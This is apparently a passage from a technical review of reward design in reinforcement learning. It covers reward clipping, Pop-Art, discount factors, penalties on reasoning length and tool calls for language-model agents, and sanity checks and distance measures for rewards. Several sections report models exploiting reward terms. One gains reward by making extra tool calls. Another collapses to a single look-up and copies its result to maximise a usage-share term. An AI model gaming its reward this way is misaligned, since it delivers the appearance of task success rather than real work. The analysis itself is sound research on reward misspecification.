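Zhang and colleagues say the cap worked because it helped the critic, the network that predicts returns, to learn. Rare fast movements had produced extreme penalties, which made the critic's estimates very inaccurate. For the pendulum, the cap reduced the critic's average squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000.

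I doubt this is the whole explanation, because the cap also changes the objective. The pendulum has to move fast before it can balance, and the cap reduces the penalty for that phase. Zhang and colleagues also tried the swing-up problem with a numerical optimiser that used the exact dynamics and no critic, so critic errors could not affect the result. It too almost stopped balancing the pendulum once the speed penalty was large enough. This doesn't prove that the best solution had changed, because such an optimiser can settle on a local optimum.

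### Normalising values instead of rewards

Clipping helps the same learning rate work across games with very different scores. In a neural network with several layers, doubling the numbers it has to predict roughly quadruples the size of the updates to its lower layers, so a learning rate that suits a game with scores of 1 would be far too high for a game with scores of 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the rewards unchanged.

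The network produces a normalised output g, and the learner calculates the value of an action as

value = σg + μ

where μ and σ are running estimates of the average and spread of the returns it has been trying to predict. The network learns to predict (return − μ)/σ, which stays in a moderate range whatever the game. Whenever μ and σ change, the method also adjusts the last layer of the network so that the values stay exactly as they were.

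Suppose μ is 18 and σ is 8. When the agent is at the exit, the network outputs −1 for finishing at once and 1 for starting the sub-task, which correspond to values of 10 and 26. The agent then receives some larger returns elsewhere, and the estimates move to μ = 26 and σ = 16. The adjusted outputs are −1 and 0, which still correspond to values of 10 and 26. The agent still prefers the sub-task, because both values are computed with the same μ and σ.

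Subtracting an average from each reward, by contrast, would be a constant shift, with all the effects described above. Subtracting an average from each value is safe because the learner does it once per comparison, whereas a shift in the rewards adds up over every step of a path. (Methods that normalise rewards within a group of answers to the same question are a separate matter.)

The learner with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped learner on 32 of 57 Atari games. Its median advantage was only 0.4% of the gap between random and human play, but its average advantage was 34%, so it must have done much better on a few games. *Centipede* and *Gopher* were among these, but it did much worse on *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*. Some games are harder to learn with their true scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues aimed to remove clipping without losing performance overall, not to raise scores.

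Another way to reduce large numbers is to compress them, for example with a square root. Taking the square root of each reward shrinks 30 to 5.48 but leaves each step cost at 1, so the agent skips the sub-task, as in the table at the start. Taking the square root of whole returns turns 10 and 26 into 3.16 and 5.10, which preserves their order.

Taking square roots preserves the order of the options only when their outcomes are certain. Suppose the sub-task succeeds a quarter of the time, returning 26 after a success and 6 after a failure. Its average return is 11, still better than the 10 from finishing at once. But a learner that averages the square roots gets 0.25 × 5.10 + 0.75 × 2.45 = 3.11 for the sub-task, which is below 3.16, the square root of 10, so it skips the sub-task. Pop-Art avoids this because it multiplies and shifts returns, which keeps their averages in the same order.

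### Discounting

Discounting leaves the first cost at full size and shrinks the benefit that comes later. At the exit, finishing at once returns 10 whatever γ is, and the sub-task returns

−1 − γ − γ² − γ³ + 30γ⁴

| γ | Discounted costs | Discounted final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 28.82 | 24.88 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 19.68 | 16.24 |
| 0.82 | 3.04 | 13.56 | 10.52 |
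| 0.81 | 3.00 | 12.91 | 9.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 12.29 | 9.34 |

The total falls below 10 at a γ of about 0.811. If the designer cares about undiscounted returns, the regret jumps from 0 to 16 at that γ.

Longer sub-tasks need a higher γ, so a discount factor that lets the agent pursue a short sub-task can make it drop a longer one with the same net gain. For example, a 20-step sub-task with the same net gain of 16 has a final reward of 46, and the agent drops it when γ is below about 0.97.

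An agent with γ = 0.8 makes the same choices as an undiscounted agent that expects a 20% chance after each step that the task will end and give no further reward. If that risk is real, skipping the sub-task is correct. The error arises when the designer lowers γ for convenience and the risk doesn't exist.

Gathering information is a common sub-task of this kind, since it takes time now and helps only when the agent acts on it later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that maximises reward with one that also values reducing its own uncertainty. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about six observations on a diagnosis problem and two on a bandit problem. At γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was higher than the first's by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis problem and 22 points on the bandit problem. At the lower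 γ, discounting shrank the benefit of further observations too much before the planners had made enough of them to tell the possibilities apart.

Some designers lower γ on purpose to discourage delay. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, did this to shorten the written reasoning of language models. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the discount shrinks the 1 as the reasoning gets longer. For γ close to 1, the expected return of a policy is approximately

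p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is its chance of success and L is the average length of its successful attempts. The first priority is then to succeed as often as possible, and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many policies, some threshold below 1 exists above which this always holds. The optimal policies there have the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful attempts.

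Below the threshold, the agent gives up accuracy to save steps. In a version of their example, a short policy ends at step 2 and succeeds 90% of the time. A longer one always succeeds and ends at step 3 or 4 with equal probability. The two policies' returns are 0.9γ and 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³, so the short policy is better whenever γ is below about 0.93.

When a sub-task takes thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), the threshold for the discount factor γ can be very close to 1. Suppose 1,000 extra tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. The checking is worth it only if 0.9γ¹⁰⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8, which requires γ to be above about 0.99988.

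Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, based on the number of reasoning tokens. On several sets of mathematics problems, their models gave much shorter answers and were as accurate as models trained without discounting. The researchers also gave the discounted models more attempts during training, so that all the models processed a similar number of tokens. The results suggest that much of the removed reasoning wasn't needed on those problems, but the threshold for γ varies from problem to problem, so a γ that is safe for one may be too low for a harder one.

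### Why anyone trains with a low discount factor

A low γ makes returns less noisy. If every reward has independent random noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²). This factor is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9, so the learner needs fewer attempts at the lower γ to tell a good action from a lucky one.

Discounting also protects an agent that plans with an inaccurate model. Suppose there are 20 possible detours at the exit. Each takes four steps and leads to a final reward of 30 with probability 0.1 and of 10 otherwise, so a detour returns 8 on average, less than the 10 from finishing at once. The agent has tried each detour once. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, and an agent that trusts its data will conclude that this one always returns 26. At γ = 1 it takes that detour and loses 2 on average. At γ = 0.8 it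 values the detour at 9.34 and correctly finishes at once. But it would then also skip the original sub-task, which always succeeds, and get 16 less than it could.

Jiang and colleagues proved a bound in 2015 that captures this trade-off, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds on it. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from a limited number of samples and plans with a discount factor γ, but the designer judges it by a higher one, γ_eval. Its loss is at most the sum of two terms. One is the cost of looking less far ahead. With rewards between 0 and R_max, it is

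R_max/(1 − γ_eval) − R_max/(1 − γ)

The other comes from errors in the model. It shrinks as the agent collects more samples, and it grows with the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, ties aside, so errors in the model cannot mislead the agent. Jiang and colleagues left open whether the number rises gradually or jumps as γ increases. The 2018 paper found that it appears to rise gradually, so a designer can use γ to adjust how much the agent relies on its model.

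In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, intermediate values of γ worked best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate. *POMRL* (2022), which studies agents that plan across a series of related tasks, found the same pattern. Giving the agent more samples or better prior knowledge of the transitions reduced the loss and raised the best γ.

With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 100 − 10 = 90 times R_max, while the largest possible return is 100 times R_max. The loss comes near 90 times R_max only if almost all the reward arrives late and the agent has to give up something early to get it, as in a costly sub-task. A low γ is therefore easiest to justify when data are scarce and the important rewards come soon. An agent that can draw unlimited samples from a simulator benefits less from a low γ and can still lose the whole value of a long sub-task.

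## Do penalties on length and tool calls make language-model agents skip useful steps?

Any harm that clipping or discounting rewards does to long sub-tasks is usually accidental, but developers of language models also penalize steps on purpose. A model that reasons at length, or calls an outside tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, takes longer and costs more to run, and some services bill for every call. Developers therefore lower the reward as the number of tokens or calls grows. Part of that penalty may reflect the time and money the steps actually take. The rest is a shaping reward, like the penalty that made the agent at the exit skip its sub-task.

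### How much tool use is wasted?

Training can make a model call tools far too often. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that calls tools even for trivial questions after reinforcement learning with tools. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize unnecessary calls unless they make the answer worse.

Some rewards also encourage extra calls. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models to carry out tasks on simulated banking, calendar and shopping services. Part of their reward is the share of required steps the model completes. Any extra call might match another required step, so the model can gain reward by making more calls unless something offsets that gain.

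Extra tool calls can also lower accuracy. Chen, Tang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before training it themselves. It solved 90.2% of the problems when reasoning in text, but only 64.6% when prompted to use tools.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately trained a model to make wasteful calls. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems. Every factual question carried a meaningless label resembling a web-index tag. When they attached the label to mathematics problems from GSM8K, the model's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the label. They then trained with a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The search rate on labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0%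 to 92.8%. Accuracy on unlabelled problems also rose, from 84.4% to 88.8%, so fewer searches cannot explain the whole improvement, but the penalty did remove useless calls without reducing accuracy on these problems.

### The price of one more call

A charge can remove useful calls as well. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the designer charges 0.1 for each tool call. The model answers 80% of questions correctly without a call and 88% with one. Its expected reward is 0.80 without the call and 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78 with it, so the optimal policy is to answer without the call. In general, the call pays only if

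rise in accuracy > charge

and the switching point here is a charge of 0.08.

If a call really costs only a hundredth of what a correct answer is worth, an agent that skips it to avoid the 0.1 penalty gives up a net gain of 0.07 per question. Over 1,000 questions, it saves 1,000 calls and gets 80 more answers wrong.

Developers use several kinds of penalty, which affect different calls. The table shows how much a call must raise accuracy to be worth making, if the model is right 80% of the time without that call.

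| Form | First call | Third call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per call, on every attempt | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.1 per call, on correct answers only | 8.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Two free calls, then 0.1 per call | Any rise | 10 points |
| Hard limit of two calls | Any rise | Never worth making |

The second form discourages tool calls less on hard questions, because a model that usually fails seldom incurs the penalty. If the model is right 20% of the time, the first call needs to raise accuracy by 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 10 points when every attempt is penalized.

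That uniform penalty also reduces the reward most on problems that need many steps. If solving a problem earns a reward of 1 and each call is penalized 0.1, ten calls cancel the whole reward, so the agent gains nothing by making them even if it would always fail without them. Token penalties have the same effect. At 0.0001 per token, 8,000 tokens of reasoning must raise the chance of a correct answer by 80 percentage points to offset the penalty.

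The effect of a hard limit depends on how the training program treats attempts that exceed it. Suppose tool calls raise accuracy from 80% to 88% when the attempt finishes, but 15% of attempts with calls run over the limit. If the program counts those as failures, attempts with calls succeed only 0.85 × 0.88 = 74.8% of the time, which is below 80%, so the model learns to stop calling. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) avoids this bias by leaving such attempts out of the calculation. That makes sense if the limit exists only for training. If users face the same limit, 74.8% is the true success rate, and leaving out the failures makes the calls look better than they are.

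### A proven condition for dropping tools

Some designers subtract a penalty η for a wrong answer. Turning a wrong answer into a right one then gains 1 + η, so a call pays if

rise in accuracy > charge / (1 + η)

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching condition for an agent that answers questions about live video. The agent sees the four most recent frames at low resolution. It can answer at once, zoom in, recall an earlier event or wait for more video. If every tool raises accuracy by less than the smallest tool penalty divided by 1 + η, using any tool earns less reward on average than answering at once.

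In their settings, η is 0.5 and the largest charge is 0.03, so the threshold is at most 0.03/1.5, or 2 points of accuracy. Their trained agent's tools raise accuracy by much more than that. Letting the 7-billion-parameter version zoom, but not recall or wait, raised its average score over 12 tasks from 51.4% to 56.8%. The full agent zoomed on only about 12% of questions, so zooming must have raised accuracy on those questions by something like 40 points.

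A perfect optimiser would not skip such calls to avoid a 0.03 penalty, but an agent that is still learning might. A tool that raises accuracy by 40 points on one question in 25 raises the average by only 1.6 points, so until the agent can tell which questions need the tool, it earns less by always calling it than by never calling it. Being selective also matters when an agent can wait for more evidence. On tasks where the decisive clue may come later, answering at once scored 36.6%, and delaying every answer by two or four seconds scored slightly less. An agent that learned which questions to wait for, and also checked whether it had seen enough, scored 50.7%.

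In response, Li and colleagues altered most of the training questions by lowering the resolution, removing history or asking them too early, so that each tool was useful in about a quarter of cases. They also added a bonus for evidence that makes the correct answer more probable according to a frozen copy of the model.

| | 7-billion model: zoom rate | Score | 8-billion model: zoom rate | Score |
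|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training as an agent | 0.06% | 55.4% | 25.6% | 60.5% |
| Trained without the bonus | 0% | 57.8% | 15.1% | 62.3% |
| Trained with the bonus | 12.3% | 62.6% | 25.8% | 67.9% |

Every trained model in the table was subject to the penalty, so the comparison shows the effect of the bonus but not of the penalty. The larger model is better evidence of a loss because its zoom rate fell by two-fifths without the bonus, while the smaller model hardly zoomed to begin with. Without the bonus, the two models also scored 1.3 and 1.8 points lower after reinforcement learning than after the supervised training that preceded it.

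The bonus can also encourage unnecessary calls. Its weight is 0.65, so a call that raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.05 per token earns about 0.033. This is more than the largest penalty, so the agent can gain reward from a call even if it would have answered correctly without it.

### A multiplier on success

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lowers the reward for success as an attempt gets longer. Its agents handle customer-service tasks with tools that sometimes fail, so an agent may have to retry, switch to another tool or give up. A success within 12 steps earns 1, and each further step subtracts 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.3. A failure earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent completed.

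Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success and could first make one more check. Let e be the reward for success after the check and b the partial credit for failure. The check pays if it raises the chance of success by more than

0.02 × 0.8 / (e − b)

Without partial credit, b is 0. With four-fifths of the required actions done, b is 0.24.

| Steps so far | Success reward, before and after the check | Rise needed without partial credit | Rise needed with partial credit |
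|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 22 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 32 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 42 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 4.2 points | 11.4 points |
| 46 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 5.3 points | 26.7 points |

The last figure is impossible because the chance of success can rise by only 20 percentage points. Partial credit makes checks harder to justify because it narrows the gap between success and failure. From 47 steps onwards, the success reward stays at 0.3, so further steps carry no penalty.

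Longer checks earn less reward. If an agent has taken 12 steps and has an 80% chance of success, a ten-step check that guarantees success earns 0.80. Finishing immediately also earns 0.80 on average without partial credit, and 0.848 with it, so the agent has no reason to run the check.

The multiplier discourages an agent from checking work that looks finished much more than from repairing work that has plainly failed. Suppose a tool has just returned an error and the task will certainly fail if the agent stops now. Stopping earns 0.24, while taking ten more steps with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.41 on average.

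The published results show no sign of such harm. If training had suppressed checking, I would expect the agent to do badly when a tool silently returns wrong data, since only a check can reveal the error. But with the same recovery advice in the prompt, training raised the pass rate on attempts with factual errors by 10.5 points, more than for most kinds of visible failure. When no tools failed, the agent passed 64.5% of tasks after training and 64.3% before. Both comparisons test the whole training recipe, so the multiplier may still have done harm that other parts of the recipe offset.

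### Why a tiny charge can have a large effect

All these calculations compare expected rewards. The common training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, changes how much influence each reward has. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16. The program calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

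It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in cost. Take four correct attempts:

| Calls | Reward at 0.01 per call | Reward at 0.1 per call | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | −1.41 |

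Making the penalty ten times as large multiplies both the reward differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. In a group like this, a designer cannot weaken the penalty's effect by making it smaller.

Li and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. If 80% of a group answers directly, the rest use a tool with a penalty of 0.02, and all are correct, the advantages are +0.004 for answering directly and −0.016 for using the tool. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.008, would change them to +0.5 and −2.

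When one answer in a group of 16 is wrong, the size of the penalty matters again, and accuracy dominates. The standard deviation is then about 0.24, so an extra call changes the advantage by only 0.04 if the penalty is 0.01 per call, and by about 0.4 if it is 0.1.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly each question influences the model, but not which choice earns more on that question. Suppose the model answers 60% of the training questions correctly with or without a tool call, and the other 40% only with one. It currently calls the tool half the time on both kinds, with a penalty of 0.01 per call. After the division, calling has an advantage of −1 on the easy questions and +1 on the hard ones. The average is −0.2, so a model that cannot tell the two kinds apart learns to call less, even though always calling would earn 0.39 more per question than never calling. Without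 the division, the small penalty on easy questions would have little influence, and the model would learn to call more.

A model that can tell hard questions from easy ones avoids the conflict between saving steps and answering correctly, because it can learn to behave differently on each kind. The risk of skipping useful steps is greatest early in training, before the model has learned to tell them apart.

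Penalizing every tool call also causes a problem when all attempts in a group fail. Their rewards would otherwise be identical, and the model would learn nothing from them. The penalty gives the highest advantage to the failed attempt with the fewest calls, so the model learns to give up early on the hardest questions. Penalizing calls only in correct attempts avoids this. Groups with no correct attempts may be common, since Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that 38% of their training tasks produced no variation in reward until they added partial credit.

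### Budgets with slack

One remedy is to penalize only the calls beyond a reasonable number. For each training task, Abdelaziz and colleagues set a budget of 1.5 times the number of calls a reference solution needs, rounded up, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. With a budget of B calls, each excess call incurs a penalty of 0.075/B, so a seventh call on this task adds a penalty of 0.0125. Attempts that stay within the budget incur no call penalty, so there are no penalty differences between them for GRPO to magnify.

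They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with this budget, a flat budget equal to the reference number of calls, or no efficiency penalty. The table gives their scores on three tool-use tests.

| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

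The flat budget did worse than no penalty on the first two tests, which involve long, multi-step exchanges, and better on the third. A flat budget penalizes the model for looking something up before acting, even when it has to, which could explain this pattern. But the differences may be partly chance. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different model, the score on the first test fell by 6.4 points, and they described the results as within noise. The gap between the two budgets on that test is only slightly larger, at 6.6 points.

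Another term in the reward also discourages look-ups, so the real slack is smaller. The model earns up to 0.2 in proportion to the share of its calls that use a tool from the reference solution. If it makes the four required calls and two look-ups with other tools, that share drops from 1 to two-thirds, and it loses 0.067. The flat budget would deduct only 0.0375 for the same two calls. Removing the tool-share term lowered the first score by 6 points, so it was useful on the whole, but any reward based on an average over calls can penalize exploration.

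### Charging more on easy questions

A budget based on a reference solution doesn't account for what the model can do by itself. Chen, Tang and colleagues instead base the penalty on how often the model succeeds. They argue that methods such as OTC (2025), which penalise tool use whether or not the question needs it, can suppress useful attempts on hard questions.

Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts at each question and forbids tools in at least two of them, so that the group shows whether the model can manage without. Let d be the share of attempts that fail. An attempt with k more calls than the cheapest correct attempt has its reward multiplied by

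d + (1 − d) · e^(−βk)

where β sets the strength of the charge. An attempt without tools pays nothing. With β = 0.2, which I chose for illustration, one extra call costs 18% of the reward if all 16 attempts succeed, 4.5% if four succeed and 1.1% if only one does. If every correct attempt needed at least two calls, the first two are free.

Even this penalty can make the model skip useful calls on fairly easy questions. Suppose a call raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and 14 of the 16 attempts are correct. The multiplier for one extra call is then 0.84, so calling earns 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.76, less than the 0.80 from answering directly. Calling earns more only if β is below about 0.14. The multiplier also shrinks the −1 reward for badly formatted output, so the model is punished less for bad formatting when it makes extra calls.

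Chen, Tang and colleagues compared EAPO with ordinary GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems and four sets of factual questions that require several look-ups.

| Model and task | GRPO: score | GRPO: calls | EAPO: score | EAPO: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| 3 billion, factual | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
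| 7 billion, factual | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

On factual questions, the models made 21% and 28% fewer calls and still scored higher. The higher scores may instead come from the extra weight EAPO gives to uncertain tokens in correct answers. None of the compared methods applies a uniform penalty per call, so the comparisons don't show whether EAPO keeps useful calls that OTC would remove.

The penalty on tool calls seems to have had little effect on GSM8K, where it should have had the most. The larger model still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under GRPO. Almost all of those calls were probably unnecessary, since the model solved 92.0% of the problems, compared with 90.2% without tools or further training.

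### Judging each call

Yang and colleagues penalize only calls that a judge considers unnecessary, so a useful call incurs the penalty only when the judge is wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects a useful call with probability x, the expected penalty is 0.5x. A call that raises accuracy by 8 points is then not worthwhile when x exceeds 16%.

The judge's instructions make some such errors likely. The judge counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. A call that raises accuracy from 80% to 88% fails that test on most questions, because the model usually answers correctly without it. Web search had almost nothing to add on the school mathematics problems in the experiment, so this weakness could hardly appear in the results.

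*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures what each tool call contributes and applies no penalty for making the call. Its model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training, the model must give a provisional answer before the code runs and answer again after considering the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The value of the call is the second score minus the first, so it is 2 if the call corrects a mistake, −2 if it causes one, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong.

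Averaged over many attempts, that value is twice the rise in accuracy. Suppose a check turns a wrong answer right in 10% of attempts and a right answer wrong in 2%. Accuracy rises by 8 points, so the average value is 0.16. The check makes no difference in the other 88% of attempts but still counts as useful, whereas the charge of 0.1 would have removed it.

A second rule assigns credit for the final answer to parts of an attempt. If the model was already right before the call, the reasoning before the call gets the credit and the call gets none. If the model was wrong both before and after, the call isn't penalized, so the model can keep trying tools on hard questions. The trained model averaged 68.1% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best competing model of the same type. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the gap is only weak evidence for this way of scoring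 calls.

### Tool use that disappears without a charge

Tool use can fall during training even when the reward doesn't penalize it, so a fall alone doesn't prove that a penalty caused it. Kim and colleagues took a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image and trained it further on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in space. The reward didn't penalize zooming. The model used the zoom tool in about 20% of its attempts early in training and in about 2% by step 80. Over the same period, its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose to 59.2%.

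When Kim and colleagues banned zooming throughout training and testing, accuracy on these questions reached only 58.1%. Rewarding the model for zooming kept zooming frequent but improved accuracy only marginally. The best results came from encouraging more varied attempts, even though zooming still declined. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools work like scaffolding, helping the model explore during training even if it later answers without them.

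A 1.1-point difference between two training runs is modest support for that idea. But if the idea is right, penalizing tool calls early in training could lower the final accuracy of a model that ends up not needing the tool. The switching-point calculation would not include this loss, because it compares only finished policies.

*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports a far more damaging collapse in a model that answers questions by looking up entities and relations in Freebase, a large database of facts. Many of the questions need several look-ups in a row. Under one of the seven reward designs tested, the share of questions the model answered correctly using something it had looked up rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 training steps. In the next 50 steps, the average number of look-ups per question fell from 3 to 1,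 and exact-match accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero. The collapse recurred with four random seeds.

I suspect that this reward penalises look-ups indirectly, although it has no explicit penalty for them. A quarter of the reward depends on the share of look-ups that return something the model then uses in its answer. If a question needs three look-ups and only the last returns the answer, the share is one-third and the model earns 0.083. If it makes one look-up, copies a result into its answer and stops, the share is 1 and it earns 0.25, whether or not the answer is right. The two extra look-ups therefore lower the reward by 0.167, which is two-thirds of the most the model can earn for a correct answer. Sun and Kazakov report that, after the collapse, the model did quote a result after one look-up and stop. However, half of the reward depends on the types of look-up the model makes, and that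 part may favour longer searches. An indirect penalty also doesn't explain why the model improved for 250 steps before the collapse.

Counting calls can also miss a loss of useful tool use. Under another of the seven designs, the model kept making calls but stopped using what they returned. It made one look-up per question and always chose a kind that never returns an empty result. Sun and Kazakov gave it 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without access to the database. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once was 0.4 points lower with access.

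## How can a designer find and correct a reward that undervalues a sub-task?

A designer can often find the error before training by adding up the true and shaped rewards along one path with the sub-task and one without. At the exit, for example, the path with the sub-task has a true return of 26 and the path without it has 10. The penalty of 5 per step lowers the first return to 6 and leaves the second at 10, so the shaped reward ranks the paths in the wrong order. The designer can use the same sums to work out that the ranking switches at a penalty of 4 per step.

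The path with the sub-task should be the lowest-penalty one the designer can think of. If an agent takes twelve steps on the sub-task, its true return is 18, still better than 10. A penalty of 1 per step reduces its shaped return to 6, so the shaped reward also ranks this pair of paths in the wrong order. But the four-step version has a shaped return of 22 under the same penalty, so a perfect optimiser would choose it.

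Calculating these sums requires the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten autonomous driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all four thoroughly. For the others, Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

### Sanity checks on driving rewards

Those ten papers come from the survey of 19 mentioned earlier, in which Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks. The first is to look for shaping with no guarantee of being harmless. Of the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, eight were among the ten they studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed any guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one discussed a bad effect. In that paper, cars in a racing game missed the best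 line, partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

The second check compares the return for staying parked with the return for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Everyone would rank staying parked higher. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return. For example, a 2017 reward for the CARLA driving simulator gives the car 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 if a collision destroys it. Crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip returns an estimated 501, while staying parked returns 0.

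Most real decisions involve a chance of failure rather than a certain crash. The third check therefore finds the indifference point, the chance of success at which trying and not trying have the same expected return. If p is that chance, then

return from not trying = p · (return from success) + (1 − p) · (return from failure)

Rearranging gives the number of successes needed to make up for one failure:

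p/(1 − p) = (not trying − failure) / (success − not trying)

In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for a car crossing a road junction. The car loses 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 0.02 km, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

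| Drive | Steps | Total for steps | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The car therefore needs (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1) = 5.06 safe crossings for each crash, which corresponds to p = 0.835. A crash covers half the distance of a crossing, so the distance per collision is

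(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km

Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 110 metres scores the same as one that never moves. With the other rewards unchanged, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 to move that break-even point to one crash every 1,000 km.

This reward was one of only two that passed the second check. By this measure, even the strictest of the nine allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

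These rewards make a risky action look too attractive. The same calculation also reveals the opposite error, where a heavy step penalty makes a worthwhile action look too risky. Suppose the sub-task at the exit may fail. Trying it returns 26 after a success and 6 after a failure, while finishing at once returns 10, so the true indifference point is 4/20, a 20% chance of success. A penalty of 2 per step lowers the returns from trying to 18 and −2, which raises the indifference point to 60%. A designer who would want the agent to try at a 50% chance of success can see that this penalty is too large. At 5 per step, even a certain success returns only 6, so no chance of success would justify trying.

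### How far apart are two rewards?

Nobody can check every pair of paths by hand, and a learned reward may be wrong where nobody thought to look. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to measure the distance between whole reward functions. Averaging the differences between two rewards would not be a suitable measure, because doubling every reward produces large differences without changing how policies rank.

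Equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two reward functions in two stages. It first adjusts each reward, using averages over randomly drawn states and actions, so that any potential-based shaping cancels. It then measures how strongly the adjusted rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions. The resulting distance ranges from 0, when the rewards are perfectly correlated, to 1, when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

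EPIC ignores potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and a constant added to every reward. Ignoring the constant is correct for tasks that never end. But in the exit example, subtracting 5 from every reward makes the agent skip the sub-task, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero. To detect the change, the comparison has to include the steps after the task ends, where both rewards stay at 0.

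STARC, or standardised reward comparison, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the environment's transition probabilities as well. One version takes a reference policy and replaces each reward by

reward + γ · (expected value of the next state) − (value of the current state)

where the values are those of the reference policy. This removes potential-based shaping, and it also ignores any reward that a designer has moved between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The method then rescales the result to a standard size.

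Suppose the agent at the exit has only one decision, whether to begin the sub-task, and the reference policy always begins it. Under the true reward, the entry for finishing at once is 10 − 26 = −16, and every other entry is 0. A penalty of 3 per step changes −16 to −4, and a penalty of 5 changes it to +4. After rescaling, the three entries are −1, −1 and +1. The reward with the penalty of 3 is therefore at distance zero from the true reward, and the agent still begins the sub-task. The reward with the penalty of 5 is at the maximum distance, and the agent skips the sub-task. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, these distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

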